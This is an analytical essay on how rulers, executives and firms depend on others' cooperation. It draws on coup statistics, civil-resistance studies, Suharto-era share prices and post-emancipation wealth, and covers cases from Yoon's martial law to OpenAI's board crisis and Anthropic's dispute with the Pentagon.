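Rulers who lost power while alive are good evidence of whose support they needed, because somebody had to withdraw it. Rulers who died of natural causes in office are weaker evidence, because they usually still had their supporters. Similar records exist for owners who lost a political patron or most of their property.

### Who removes dictators

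In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik listed 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. The list leaves out leaders who died naturally, lost an election or a vote in a ruling body, or passed the post to an heir. Svolik could clearly establish what happened to 303 of them.

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
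|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders removed him | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Stepped down under public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Insiders here are members of the dictator's inner circle, the government, or the army and police. Leonid Brezhnev was an insider when he replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, as was Zine El Abidine Ben Ali when he replaced the president of Tunisia in 1987. Insiders remain by far the largest group when only leaders who had lasted at least a year are counted. On these numbers, Hume's sultan had more to fear from his mamluks than from his other subjects, and selectorate theory is right to concentrate on the winning coalition.

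The table puts each leader in one row, but some falls belong in two. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn riots in another town. The crowd of about 100,000 turned on him. He promised higher salaries, then ordered the security forces to clear the square. Protests spread across the country, the army refused to keep using force, and within three days Ceaușescu was under arrest. Svolik uses this as his example of a popular uprising, but the uprising succeeded because soldiers stopped obeying. Protests may likewise have prompted some of the 205 coups.

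The list also covers only leaders who were forced out. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*, which uses other data, gives a similar share for that group, with coups accounting for 246 of 374 irregular exits. But it also puts coups at only about a third of all autocrats' exits, so most autocrats never lose power to their allies. Some keep their allies content, and others have made them harmless.

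### How some leaders escape their allies

Like Myerson, Svolik starts from the problem that nobody can make a dictator keep his promises to his supporters. He argues that their only real protection is the threat to overthrow him, which is weaker than it looks because a coup can fail.

Suppose the allies hold posts and income worth 10 units, and the dictator takes a ministry worth 1 from them. If they accept this, they keep 9. If they rebel, they have an 80% chance of getting all 10 back and otherwise lose everything, so rebelling is worth 8 on average, and they accept. The ministry makes the dictator a little stronger, so the next time he takes something, a coup has only a 70% chance of success. Accepting now leaves them with 8, and rebelling is worth 7. By the fifth such step, accepting leaves them with 5 and rebelling is worth 4. If a coup had had a 95% chance of success at the start, they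 would have rebelled over the ministry.

Allies who could see the whole sequence coming would rebel at once, since 8 is far more than they will end up with. But they see only a reshuffle, and each has to guess what it means and whether the others read it the same way. Svolik thinks politburos and ruling councils help in much the way Myerson's court does, because members who meet regularly under fixed rules can easily notice a breach and are less likely to start a coup over a misunderstanding.

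Svolik calls a regime a contested autocracy while allies can still threaten the leader, and an established autocracy once they can't. Historians of the Soviet Union draw a similar line between Stalin's rule before and after the purges of the 1930s, and historians of China distinguish the earlier Mao, who listened to interests within the system, from the later Mao, who overrode them. Allies rarely bring down established autocrats. A foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein, an uprising overthrew Muammar Qaddafi, and Stalin died after a stroke. Svolik expects few leaders to become established autocrats, because they have to win several confrontations and could lose everything in any of them.

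The timing of military purges is some evidence that leaders choose when to consolidate power. For *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, Koga collected data on purges under 438 dictators in 110 countries between 1969 and 2003. The results support the idea that dictators consolidate power after a coup, successful or failed, because the officers who might resist are then less able to act together.

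Long-serving dictators face fewer coups, but this is much weaker evidence than it seems that dictators become safer over time. In a model by Pitchik (2003), the risk of a coup falls with time in office because less able dictators fall early. Suppose half of all new dictators are strong and face a 5% risk of a coup each year, while the other half are weak and face 30%. The average risk in the first year is 17.5%. After ten years nearly all the weak ones have gone, and the average risk among the survivors is about 6%, even though each dictator's own risk has stayed the same.

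Some leaders also start out strong. Sudduth reports in *Replication data for the rise predicts the fall* that leaders who used a loyal coalition to overthrow an entire regime, instead of just their predecessor, were substantially less likely to be forced out later. Such a leader may never have been under his allies' control. The histories of Stalin and Mao are better evidence than any average that a leader can escape that control, because each man's colleagues could restrain him at first but not later.

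### When large numbers of people refuse

Gene Sharp's theory is mostly about uprisings and public pressure, which account for only about a fifth of Svolik's cases. The best-known test of the theory is *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. They compared 323 "maximalist" campaigns between 1900 and 2006, meaning campaigns to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 26% for violent ones.

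They defined success strictly. They did not count a campaign as a success if foreign troops brought down the government. They also did not count Indian independence, because Britain's shrinking military resources had also been decisive. They classed a campaign as violent if it relied on bombings, kidnappings, the destruction of infrastructure or other physical harm to people or property.

Chenoweth and Stephan explain the difference largely by the size of the campaigns. More people will join a march than a guerrilla war, and soldiers are more reluctant to fire on a large unarmed crowd, which may include people they know. Campaigns in their data succeeded far more often when members of the security forces changed sides. Arendt thought such defections decided revolutions, and the Romanian case fits her view well.

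It is hard to tell, however, how much defections contribute to a regime's fall. By Kavka's reasoning, a policeman who expects the regime to fall has good reason to leave it, whatever he thinks of the protesters. Defections would then accompany successful protests even if the regime would have fallen without them. The Romanian army refused only after protests had spread across the country, so the soldiers may have seen that the regime was likely to fall and also ensured its fall by refusing.

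### Why refusal works less often now

Chenoweth and Shay extended the data beyond 2006 in *Updating nonviolent campaigns* (2022) and found that nonviolent campaigns had become less successful since 2001. Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy* reports Chenoweth's success rates for the years since 2010 as below 34% for nonviolent campaigns and 8% for violent ones. Both rates have fallen by nearly 20 percentage points, so the gap between them is about as wide as before.

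The *Nonviolent Action Lab* at Harvard's Ash Center gives a bleaker figure, reporting that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy have failed since 2010. The 34% figure must be based on a different set of movements, which shows how much these rates depend on what researchers include.

Chenoweth doubts that more brutal repression explains why nonviolent campaigns have become less successful. According to Peace Science Digest, 23% of nonviolent campaigns between 1955 and 2013 suffered mass killings, compared with 68% of violent ones, and such killings had become rarer in the last several years. But smaller-scale killing has become more common, with governments using some lethal violence against 92% of nonviolent campaigns after 2007, up from 80% between 1900 and 2006. That increase seems too small to account for the whole drop in success, unless the violence has also become better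 targeted.

Chenoweth puts more weight on rulers having learned to counter opposition movements. Waging Nonviolence (2017) lists their methods: shoring up the loyalty of elites, infiltrating and dividing opposition movements, and strengthening the government's claim to be legitimate. Keeping officers loyal protects a ruler from the kind of people who removed most of the dictators Svolik studied, and dividing the opposition worked well for the leaders in Cason and Mui's experiments. But the movements have changed too. Recent campaigns are smaller, and Chenoweth and Shay found that they more often include some street fighting or other incidental violence. No one has convincingly separated the effects of these changes. If rulers have learned, older success rates overstate how much rulers today have to fear from their subjects.

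### Objections to the comparison with violence

People don't choose their methods at random. Rebels may take up arms because a government is too ruthless or too well funded for strikes to hurt it, as when it lives on oil revenue. Suppose that some regimes are fragile, so that any campaign against them has a 60% chance, and others are solid, so that any campaign has a 20% chance. The method makes no difference at all. If 80% of nonviolent campaigns take place under fragile regimes but only 20% of violent ones do, then:

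nonviolent success = 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%

violent success = 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28%

These are almost exactly the rates Chenoweth and Stephan found. They tried to adjust for such differences between regimes in their statistical models, but could do so only for differences somebody had measured.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) reanalysed the data and found no clear basis for saying that nonviolence is substantially more effective. They found that the book had misreported some results in a way that favoured its argument, and that others no longer held after modest changes to the models. The book also used instrumental variables, a method that relies on finding something that pushes people towards one kind of resistance without affecting their chances of success in any other way. Crabtree and Holbein consider the assumptions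 behind the book's instruments implausible. They add that their findings are not evidence that nonviolence backfires.

Historians are more likely to have recorded a small, failed guerrilla war than a small protest movement that the police broke up in its first week. If failed nonviolent campaigns are missing more often than failed violent ones, the comparison overstates the relative success of nonviolence. The comparison also depends on whether researchers classify a mostly peaceful movement with a violent fringe as violent or nonviolent.

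These problems are serious for anyone choosing between nonviolent and violent resistance. They matter less for whether rulers depend on obedience, because that requires only that mass refusal sometimes brings rulers down, whether or not it works better than violence. The Romanian case and dozens of others show that it sometimes does. It is harder to say how often, because even the 34% rate covers only discontent that grew into a campaign, and most never does.

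### What Suharto's health was worth to his friends

Business owners can depend on a single ruler much as a ruler depends on his generals. In Indonesia under President Suharto, who ruled for more than thirty years, people assumed that companies with ties to his family made money because of those ties. Company profits cannot show whether this was true, because a favoured firm may spend its gains on staying in favour, and an owner who is good at making powerful friends may also be good at business.

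In *Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (2001), the economist Raymond Fisman studied how share prices responded to rumours about Suharto's health. He used an event study, which compares prices just before and after a piece of news. If shares in his friends' companies fall further than other shares when Suharto seems ill, the difference reflects what investors think the friendship is worth.

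Fisman studied 79 companies on the Jakarta Stock Exchange that belonged to the country's largest business groups. A consulting firm in Jakarta had rated how much each group's profits depended on political connections, from 1 (least) to 5 (most). Groups belonging to Suharto's children and his old allies got a 5. Fisman then found six episodes between 1995 and 1997 when worrying news about Suharto's health reached the market.

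In all six episodes, the companies more dependent on Suharto did worse. The largest effect came in July 1996, when the government announced that Suharto was going to Germany for a check-up. Over the next few days, each step up the dependence scale went with a return about 0.95 percentage points lower, so the return for a company rated 5 was about 3.8 points lower than for a company rated 1.

The value of the connections can't be determined from the 3.8-point gap alone. One would expect a gap of about that size if they made up a quarter of a firm's value and the news made Suharto's departure 15 percentage points more likely, or if they made up half its value and the news made his departure 7.5 points more likely.

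Fisman therefore used the fall in the whole market as a measure of how seriously investors took each rumour. The gap between companies grew with the size of that fall, and his estimate for the most and least connected companies comes to

gap = 4 × (0.19 + 0.28 × percentage fall in the market)

In August 1997, Raymond Fisman asked investment bankers in Jakarta how far the market would have dropped if Suharto had died suddenly. The most common answer was 20%. With a drop of that size, he estimated that the share prices of the companies closest to Suharto would have fallen about 23 percentage points more than those of the least connected companies. This estimate is the source of the claim that connections accounted for nearly a quarter of the value of Suharto's friends' companies.

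The direction of the result is convincing. Shares in connected companies did not fall further than others when the government floated the currency in August 1997, or when the American stock market dropped by more than 2%, as they should have if these companies were simply more sensitive to bad news.

The size of the gap is far less certain. If the bankers' estimate should have been 10%, the gap would be about 12 points, and if it should have been 30%, about 34. Fisman acknowledges that none of the actual rumours was nearly as serious as a sudden death. The full equation also predicts that shares in the least connected companies would have risen by about 6% while the market fell by 20%. The equation probably doesn't hold so far from the data, although those shares could have risen if the companies expected to take business from Suharto's friends.

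Suharto resigned in May 1998 amid riots and a currency collapse, and his longtime associate B. J. Habibie succeeded him. Shares in his children's companies had dropped drastically over the preceding months, but across all the companies Fisman found no systematic link between returns and political dependence. He attributes this to the turmoil, thin trading and investors having seen the resignation coming. A later World Bank paper, *Does Democratization Promote Competition*, supports his main finding using market share instead of stock returns. Manufacturers with ties to Suharto lost a substantial share of their markets after he resigned.

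Connections seem to be worth much less where more people share political power. Fisman cites a study of what happened to share prices after the American senator Henry Jackson died unexpectedly. Shares in companies with ties to him fell slightly, and shares in companies close to his successor on a committee rose slightly. Vanderbilt University's *Firms can lose big when politicians die unexpectedly* (2009) describes larger losses for family-dominated companies, but the extra drop was only a little over 1%.

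By Emerson's rule, Suharto had a good deal of power over the owners closest to him, because they could not get his protection anywhere else and no one else could promise that it would outlast him. Even by the 23-point estimate, though, most of a well-connected company's value lay in its factories, staff and customers, or in connections that investors expected to survive.

### Families who lost their property

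If powerful people have nothing but their position, their families should end up much like everyone else's once that position is gone. The American South after the Civil War is one test of this. Before the war, enslaved people made up about half of all Southern wealth. Only 21% of white households owned enslaved people, and less than half a percent owned more than fifty. Emancipation ended this form of wealth, almost everywhere without compensating owners. Between 1860 and 1870, wealth fell by 38% for the median white Southern household and by 75% at the 90th percentile.

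In *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock*, Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2019) followed such families through the census. They compared households that were equally rich in 1860 but held different amounts of their wealth in enslaved people, so emancipation cost some much more than others.

Part of the evidence comes from surnames. Among households near the top, about 80% of those with a typical slaveholding surname had probably owned slaves, compared with 40% of those without one. By 1870 the first group was about 15% poorer than the second. Since the groups differed by 40 percentage points in slave ownership, actual slaveholders must have ended up about 38% poorer (15 divided by 0.40) than neighbours who had been equally rich but owned no slaves.

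By 1900 the sons of slaveholders had caught up with the sons of those neighbours. By 1940 the slaveholders' grandsons were more likely than the neighbours' grandsons to have attended high school or college and to have white-collar jobs. These findings come from an earlier version of the paper. The version that Ager and colleagues published in 2021 reports slightly weaker results, in which the sons "almost entirely recovered" and the grandsons only drew level.

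The 1900 census did not record wealth, so the study assigned each son the typical wealth for his occupation and area. Two farmers in the same county look equally rich even if one owns ten times as much land. The study also measures recovery relative to other white Southerners, and the whole region had fallen behind. In 1940, the grandsons of rich Southerners who had probably owned no slaves still earned about 6 to 10% less, judging by their occupations, than the grandsons of equally rich Northerners.

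Most former slaveholders kept their land, which must have helped, but the neighbours in the comparison kept theirs too. Ager and colleagues also doubt that the sons had inherited unusual business sense, because they recovered just as well in towns, where the comparison families were often merchants and manufacturers. Experience of running plantations does not seem to explain the recovery either, because sons also recovered in counties that grew little cotton.

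Social networks are the study's preferred explanation, although it could not isolate their effect. Slaveholders' sons tended to marry into other slaveholding families, especially ones that had lost less than their own. (The census does not name a wife's parents, so the study had to estimate her background from her first name, birthplace and age.) Relatives could provide capital or a job. In North Carolina, more than 60% of the owners of the new textile mills came from prominent planter or farming families. In Greene County, Georgia, Edward Copelan, whose family had lost its slaves and much of its wealth, gave up farming to work as a clerk and became a successful merchant.

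After 1949, the Chinese Communist Party took land and other assets from rich families and redistributed them, and during the Cultural Revolution it suspended higher education. The economist Alberto Alesina and four colleagues followed the effects across three generations in *Persistence through Revolutions* (2020). The children of the old elite earned 18% less than their peers from other families, according to *Riches to Rags and Back Again*, NBER's summary of the study. But the grandchildren, who grew up as markets returned, earned about 16% more than their peers and had about 11% more schooling.

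These families could hardly have passed on land or money. Alesina and colleagues argue that they passed on skills and attitudes that help people become rich, and that ties among relatives also survived. One of their examples is the founder of the electronics chain GOME, who collected rubbish as a child to survive and became one of the richest men in China. The averages are better evidence than his story, but they cover only families that stayed in China and lived through the campaigns. The descendants of landlords who fled or died might have done worse or better.

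In both countries, skills and family ties outlasted property, and they helped families regain comfort and status more readily than control over other people. A landlord who owned most of a village's fields could decide who farmed them, which his grandson cannot do with a salary 16% above the average. Former slaveholders had to offer freed people better terms than slavery because freed people could leave. Planters fought this with laws against vagrancy and against luring workers away from their employers, which in Emerson's terms were attempts to cut off the workers' alternatives. Ager and colleagues think the laws never fully stopped people from moving. So the slaveholders' control over labour had depended on a legal order that let them hold people by force, and their families' skills and connections were not enough to restore that control.

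### Orders that nobody gave

These records count rulers who fell, campaigns that formed and connections that came under threat. They all leave out the orders that a ruler never gave because he expected his army to refuse, and the coups that officers never attempted because they expected to lose.

*Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* records 106 attempts by leaders to extend their own power or term illegally, of which 86 succeeded. This success rate can overstate leaders' control because it leaves out those who expected to fail and never tried. Suppose 100 leaders want to cancel an election, and 70 drop the idea because they know the army won't go along. The other 30 go ahead, and 24 succeed. The recorded success rate is 80%, though only 24 of the 100 got what they wanted and the army restrained most of the others without doing anything.

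*Leadership Transitions and Survival* finds that plotters' expected chance of success significantly affects whether they attempt a coup. An absence of coups is therefore as hard to interpret as a workforce's record of never refusing an order.

Rulers and their supporters leave the clearest evidence when one of them guesses wrong. Ceaușescu called the rally in Bucharest and brought the crowd there himself, apparently because he was sure it would cheer. He was not responding to a crowd already in the capital.

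## Six cases of powerful people testing their control

Six well-documented confrontations provide some of the detail that averages over hundreds of rulers can't, such as how a particular order failed or why people carried out an order they hated. In each, someone with clear formal authority did something that others opposed, and we can trace whom that person needed, who went along, what people lost by refusing, and how the confrontation ended.

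### Yoon Suk Yeol's six hours of martial law

South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law in a war or a comparable emergency, but he has to lift it if a majority of all members of the National Assembly ask him to. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at about 10:30 p.m. on December 3, 2024, though there was no war. His party held only 108 of the Assembly's 300 seats, and his decree banned political activity, including the Assembly's.

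To keep martial law in force, Yoon needed soldiers and police to stop 151 members from meeting and voting. Kim (2026) recounts in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* that lawmakers got past a blockade of heavily armed soldiers and police, some by climbing the fence. By about 1 a.m., 190 were in the chamber, including 18 from Yoon's own party, and all voted to end martial law. The troops came fairly close to preventing this, since the motion would have failed if they had kept out another 40.

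Few people openly refused. Yoon called 11 Cabinet members to his office before declaring martial law, and several testified that he told them his decision without inviting discussion. None of them stopped him. The commander of the special forces testified that Yoon telephoned and told him to have people dragged out of the Assembly chamber, which Yoon disputed. The commander's soldiers broke windows to enter the building but never reached the Assembly members. An army colonel testified that he told reinforcements to wait at a bridge instead of coming to the Assembly. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited the quick end of martial law to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their duties passively.

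Moving slowly is a low-risk way to refuse an order. Kavka's policeman obeys because an officer above him will punish open disobedience, but an officer can't easily tell whether a unit is reluctant or stuck in traffic. Soldiers who delay don't have to know whether others will delay too, and if the order stands, they can say they were on their way. Delay was enough here because the Assembly could act within hours. It would have been much less effective against an order that Yoon could have repeated every day for a month.

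Other people did obey Yoon. He had ordered drones into North Korea around October 2024, hoping to provoke an attack that would justify martial law, and the military flew them. Flying drones over a hostile neighbour looks more like ordinary military work than breaking into a parliament does, so the people involved probably had less reason to hesitate. After his impeachment, Yoon also used officials "like a private army" to resist arrest, in words reported by Fox News (2026). His guards turned investigators away on January 3, 2025, but most of them stood aside when the police came back in force twelve days later.

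His party also did not turn against him immediately. It boycotted the first impeachment vote, which failed. A week later the motion passed with 204 votes, four more than it needed, and at least 12 of those votes must have come from its members.

The courts have since punished both Yoon and people who helped him. In February 2026 a judge found him guilty of rebellion and sentenced him to life in prison, though the prosecutor had asked for death, according to AP's *Former South Korean President Yoon receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026). He appealed. In July the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence for bypassing the Cabinet, falsifying the proclamation and resisting arrest, and that ruling is final. He won one case in September, when an appeals court acquitted him of perjury, according to Yonhap's *Ex-President Yoon acquitted of perjury in appellate trial* (2026).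 On December 4 the same court cut his sentence for the drone operation from 30 years to 23. Yonhap's *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) adds that his defence minister also got 23 years and his counterintelligence chief 10.

So obeying turned out to be far more dangerous than dawdling. An officer deciding what to do at 11 p.m. could not have known this, because dawdling would have been more dangerous if martial law had held. But South Korea had imprisoned two former presidents in the 1990s for their parts in an earlier coup, so he had some reason to suspect that obeying was the greater risk.

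### Liz Truss and the people who lent to her government

British prime ministers have wide formal powers over taxes as long as their party supports them, and Liz Truss had a majority of about 70 in the House of Commons. On September 23, 2022, less than three weeks after she took office, her finance minister Kwasi Kwarteng announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year. The government planned to borrow the money and had not published the independent forecast that normally comes with a budget.

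Investors sold the pound, which fell to a record low against the dollar three days later. They also sold British government bonds, and the interest rate on 30-year bonds rose by more than a percentage point within days. No one had to organise the selling, which is typical of the structural power of investors.

Some of the sellers had hardly any choice. Many pension funds had borrowed to buy long-term government bonds. Suppose a fund holds £100 million of these bonds, bought with £70 million of borrowed money and £30 million of its own. If long-term interest rates rise by one percentage point, the bonds lose about a fifth of their value, leaving them worth £80 million and shrinking the fund's own stake to £10 million. Its lenders demand more security, so it sells bonds to raise the cash. Those sales push prices down further, and similar funds have to sell too.

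The Bank of England stopped this cycle by buying about £19 billion of bonds. Its economists later estimated that forced selling by such funds had caused at least half of the fall in prices. Truss has blamed the Bank and other regulators for letting the funds become so fragile. She is partly right, but her budget set off the selling, and a government that borrows heavily depends on the financial health of its lenders, whether or not it knows about it.

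The Bank said its buying would end on October 14. That day, Truss dismissed Kwarteng and gave up one of her largest tax cuts. His successor, Jeremy Hunt, reversed most of the others three days later, and Truss announced her resignation on October 20, after 44 days in office.

Investors could raise the cost of borrowing for Liz Truss's budget, but only Conservative members of parliament could remove her. In their final leadership ballot, 113 of 357 had voted for her, and she won because the wider party membership backed her. A leader with more support among her colleagues might have dropped the budget and stayed in office.

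The case is weaker evidence that markets dictate policy in general. In 2017 the United States government also borrowed to pay for large tax cuts, and nothing similar happened. Truss made her announcement when inflation was about 10%, without a forecast and shortly after dismissing the Treasury's most senior official. Perhaps she could have passed half her tax cuts if she had moved more slowly. Her choices made a difference, since her rival Rishi Sunak had campaigned against unfunded tax cuts, but like Cédras in Haiti, she got a result she did not want.

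### How Mikhail Khodorkovsky lost Yukos

In 2003 Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia. His group had bought control of the oil company Yukos in the mid-1990s for about $300 million, in privatisation auctions that well-connected bankers had largely arranged among themselves. By 2003 Yukos produced almost a fifth of the country's oil. As the main owner, he could negotiate to sell a stake to an American oil company and promote a pipeline to China. He was also giving money to opposition parties. At a televised meeting that February, he confronted President Vladimir Putin about corruption in a state oil company.

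Khodorkovsky had warnings. Two other tycoons had already fled abroad after falling out with the Kremlin, and police arrested his business partner that July. He stayed in Russia, and in October armed agents arrested him on his plane at a Siberian airport. The tax authorities demanded more than $27 billion from Yukos while the courts froze assets it could have sold to pay. In December 2004 the state auctioned off the company's main production unit. A firm with no record of doing business won, and within days the state-owned oil company Rosneft had bought that firm. Khodorkovsky stayed in prison until Putin pardoned him in December 2013.

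Some people objected. Putin's chief of staff resigned, and the prime minister criticised the arrest in public and lost his job a few months later. Foreign banks withdrew the loans that another state company, Gazprom, had arranged for the auction, because an American court had ordered the sale halted. Their withdrawal may have affected which state company got the oil fields, but Yukos still lost them.

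The other tycoons had the most to fear from a president who could take a company. Together they controlled much of Russian industry, but they did little beyond expressing concern. Like the leaders in Cason and Mui's confiscation game, Putin had taken from one and left the others something to lose. Roman Abramovich, who was merging his oil company with Yukos, pulled out of the deal and sold his company to Gazprom in 2005 for about $13 billion. Investors didn't restrain Putin for long either. Russian shares fell sharply after the arrest, but oil prices were rising, and within six months the market was higher than before.

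By Emerson's rule, Khodorkovsky's position was worse than it looked. Russia needed the oil and the engineers who produced it, but it didn't need him, and the engineers kept working for Rosneft. He needed the courts to treat the shares as his, and he had no alternative to them within Russia. Foreign courts did protect some of the money. A tribunal in The Hague awarded Yukos's former majority shareholders $50 billion in 2014, and the Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's final appeal in 2025, but the shareholders have had great trouble collecting the award.

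Putin depended on other people throughout the affair, including the prosecutors, tax inspectors and judges who carried it out, but the people he depended on changed. Before 2003 the Kremlin had to bargain over oil with private owners who could fund its opponents. Afterwards it relied more on officials such as Igor Sechin, a close aide to Putin who became chairman of Rosneft in 2004. Sechin owed his post to Putin and would have found it much harder than Khodorkovsky to act independently.

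### Mark Zuckerberg's votes

Investors at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, have had a much weaker hand than the people who lent to Truss's government. Most of Mark Zuckerberg's shares carry ten votes each, and the ones that other investors can buy carry one. If he owns a fraction b of the company, all in ten-vote shares, and everyone else has ordinary ones, then

his share of the votes = 10b / (10b + 1 − b)

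He owns about 13.6% of the company but has about 61% of the votes. He could sell 30% of his shares and still outvote everyone else combined, because he keeps a majority until his stake falls to about 9%. The directors can advise him, but he has enough votes to replace them.

He has used this freedom mainly to pay for virtual reality. Reality Labs, the division that makes headsets and virtual worlds, lost more than $10 billion in 2021 and nearly $14 billion in 2022. Meta's shares lost about three quarters of their value between September 2021 and November 2022. In October 2022, Altimeter, an investment firm, published a letter asking Zuckerberg to cut staff by a fifth and limit spending on virtual reality to $5 billion a year.

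Zuckerberg then cut about 21,000 jobs in two rounds, nearly a quarter of the workforce and more than Altimeter had asked for. But Reality Labs lost about $16 billion in 2023 and nearly $18 billion in 2024, each more than three times the limit Altimeter had proposed. Shareholders have repeatedly proposed giving every share one vote. These proposals have won well over half of the votes that Zuckerberg doesn't control, but he has defeated them every time.

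It isn't clear why Zuckerberg gave way on jobs. He may have decided that the investors were right about Meta having too many staff. Or he may have worried about the share price because Meta pays its engineers partly in shares and they can leave for other companies. In that case he depended on investors indirectly, because a falling share price could drive away engineers and his voting control could not keep them. The shares nearly tripled in 2023 while the losses on virtual reality grew, so he had no need to give way on virtual reality. He kept the division going for more than three years after the Altimeter letter before Meta cut about a tenth of its staff in January 2026.

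Zuckerberg is much less free in his dealings with Apple. In 2021 Apple began requiring apps to ask iPhone users before tracking them, and Meta estimated that this would cost it about $10 billion in sales the following year. Zuckerberg's 61% of Meta's votes didn't help him against Apple's rule. He has said that he wants Meta to own the next computing platform so that it doesn't have to follow other companies' rules, and headsets were supposed to be that platform. He was free to spend tens of billions of dollars trying to escape this dependence, but so far Meta still reaches most of its users through phones that run Apple's or Google's software.

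### The five days when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman

On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with them. They had the authority to do this because a nonprofit controlled the company and its directors answered to no shareholders. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had no seat on the board and learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

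By Monday, Microsoft had offered Altman a job running a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join him there unless the board resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs for all of them. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier, also signed. Late on Tuesday, the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

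This is an unusually clear example of joint refusal, and it worked because employees risked unusually little by refusing. An employee who walks out alone normally loses her salary and perhaps her career, but these employees could expect to do the same work at a richer company with most of their colleagues. They could also see from the letter how many others were ready to leave. Many had a financial reason to sign too, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale was in doubt without Altman. So we can't infer from the number of signatures how many people thought the board was wrong about him.

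The board could have held out. It still had its legal authority, and one director reportedly argued that letting the company collapse might be consistent with its mission. But if nearly everyone had left, the directors would have controlled an office and some contracts while Altman built similar systems at Microsoft. Their authority was useful only as long as the staff stayed, though they would depend less on staff if AI could do the same work.

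Altman still depended on others after the dismissal. Before it, he needed four votes on a board that was suspicious of him. Afterwards the board was friendlier, but he had kept his job only because employees and one very large investor wanted him to, and they all knew it. He rejoined the board in March 2024, after a law firm's review concluded that his conduct had not required his removal.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

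A company can usually decide what it will sell and on what terms. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked the US Department of Defense for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which keeps it out of defence work.

Anthropic sued, and two courts have ruled differently. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes two parallel designations under different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

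The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A supplier that can change how a weapon system's software behaves has some of the leverage that soldiers have, because it might refuse in the middle of an operation. The Pentagon objected to depending on a company that had already said there were things it would not do. OpenAI had also agreed to supply the Pentagon, which made it easier to turn Anthropic away.

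The government has leverage over Anthropic well beyond the defence contracts. In the summer of 2026, the company suspended two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Fortune (2026). But Anthropic survived the designation comfortably, and on November 19 it raised $81 billion in the largest stock market debut on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). A smaller supplier that depended on government contracts might have failed before its case reached an appeals court.

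### Six weeks' delay and its effect on the race

Eleven days after the stock market debut, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Amodei wanted time to improve security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as Anthropic intends, and said no incident had prompted the decision. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety-related projects, Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

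Investors don't seem to have minded the delay, though they should have objected if competition dictates what firms do. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to the Reuters report that Parekh (2026) relays in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. One day's price is weak evidence, because the essay announcing the delay also proposed new laws that investors might have liked. They might also have thought the delay would make little difference.

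They would have been right about that if modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is correct. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The postponement is only about a twentieth of the six-week delay at Anthropic, because the company's other research continues in the meantime and a new pretraining run is only one of the ways models improve.

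A second measure in the same announcement looks less dramatic but would probably matter more. After it trains each new frontier model, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland expects that if Anthropic keeps doing this until AI can do the research by itself, that point will come about two weeks later than it otherwise would, and AI that can do nearly all office work will come about four weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and estimates a 37-day delay in the arrival of superintelligence. A wait also slows research less than its length suggests, because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All of these estimates depend on one model of how AI progress speeds up, which nobody has been able to test against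 an actual speed-up.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei describing six weeks as "very substantial" in a race whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with the forecasters' estimate. Anthropic could lose a good part of its lead in six weeks with little effect on when the first dangerous system appears, because other companies are close behind. One reader of the post asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't yet rule that out, though another reader thought an employee would expose a fake pause.

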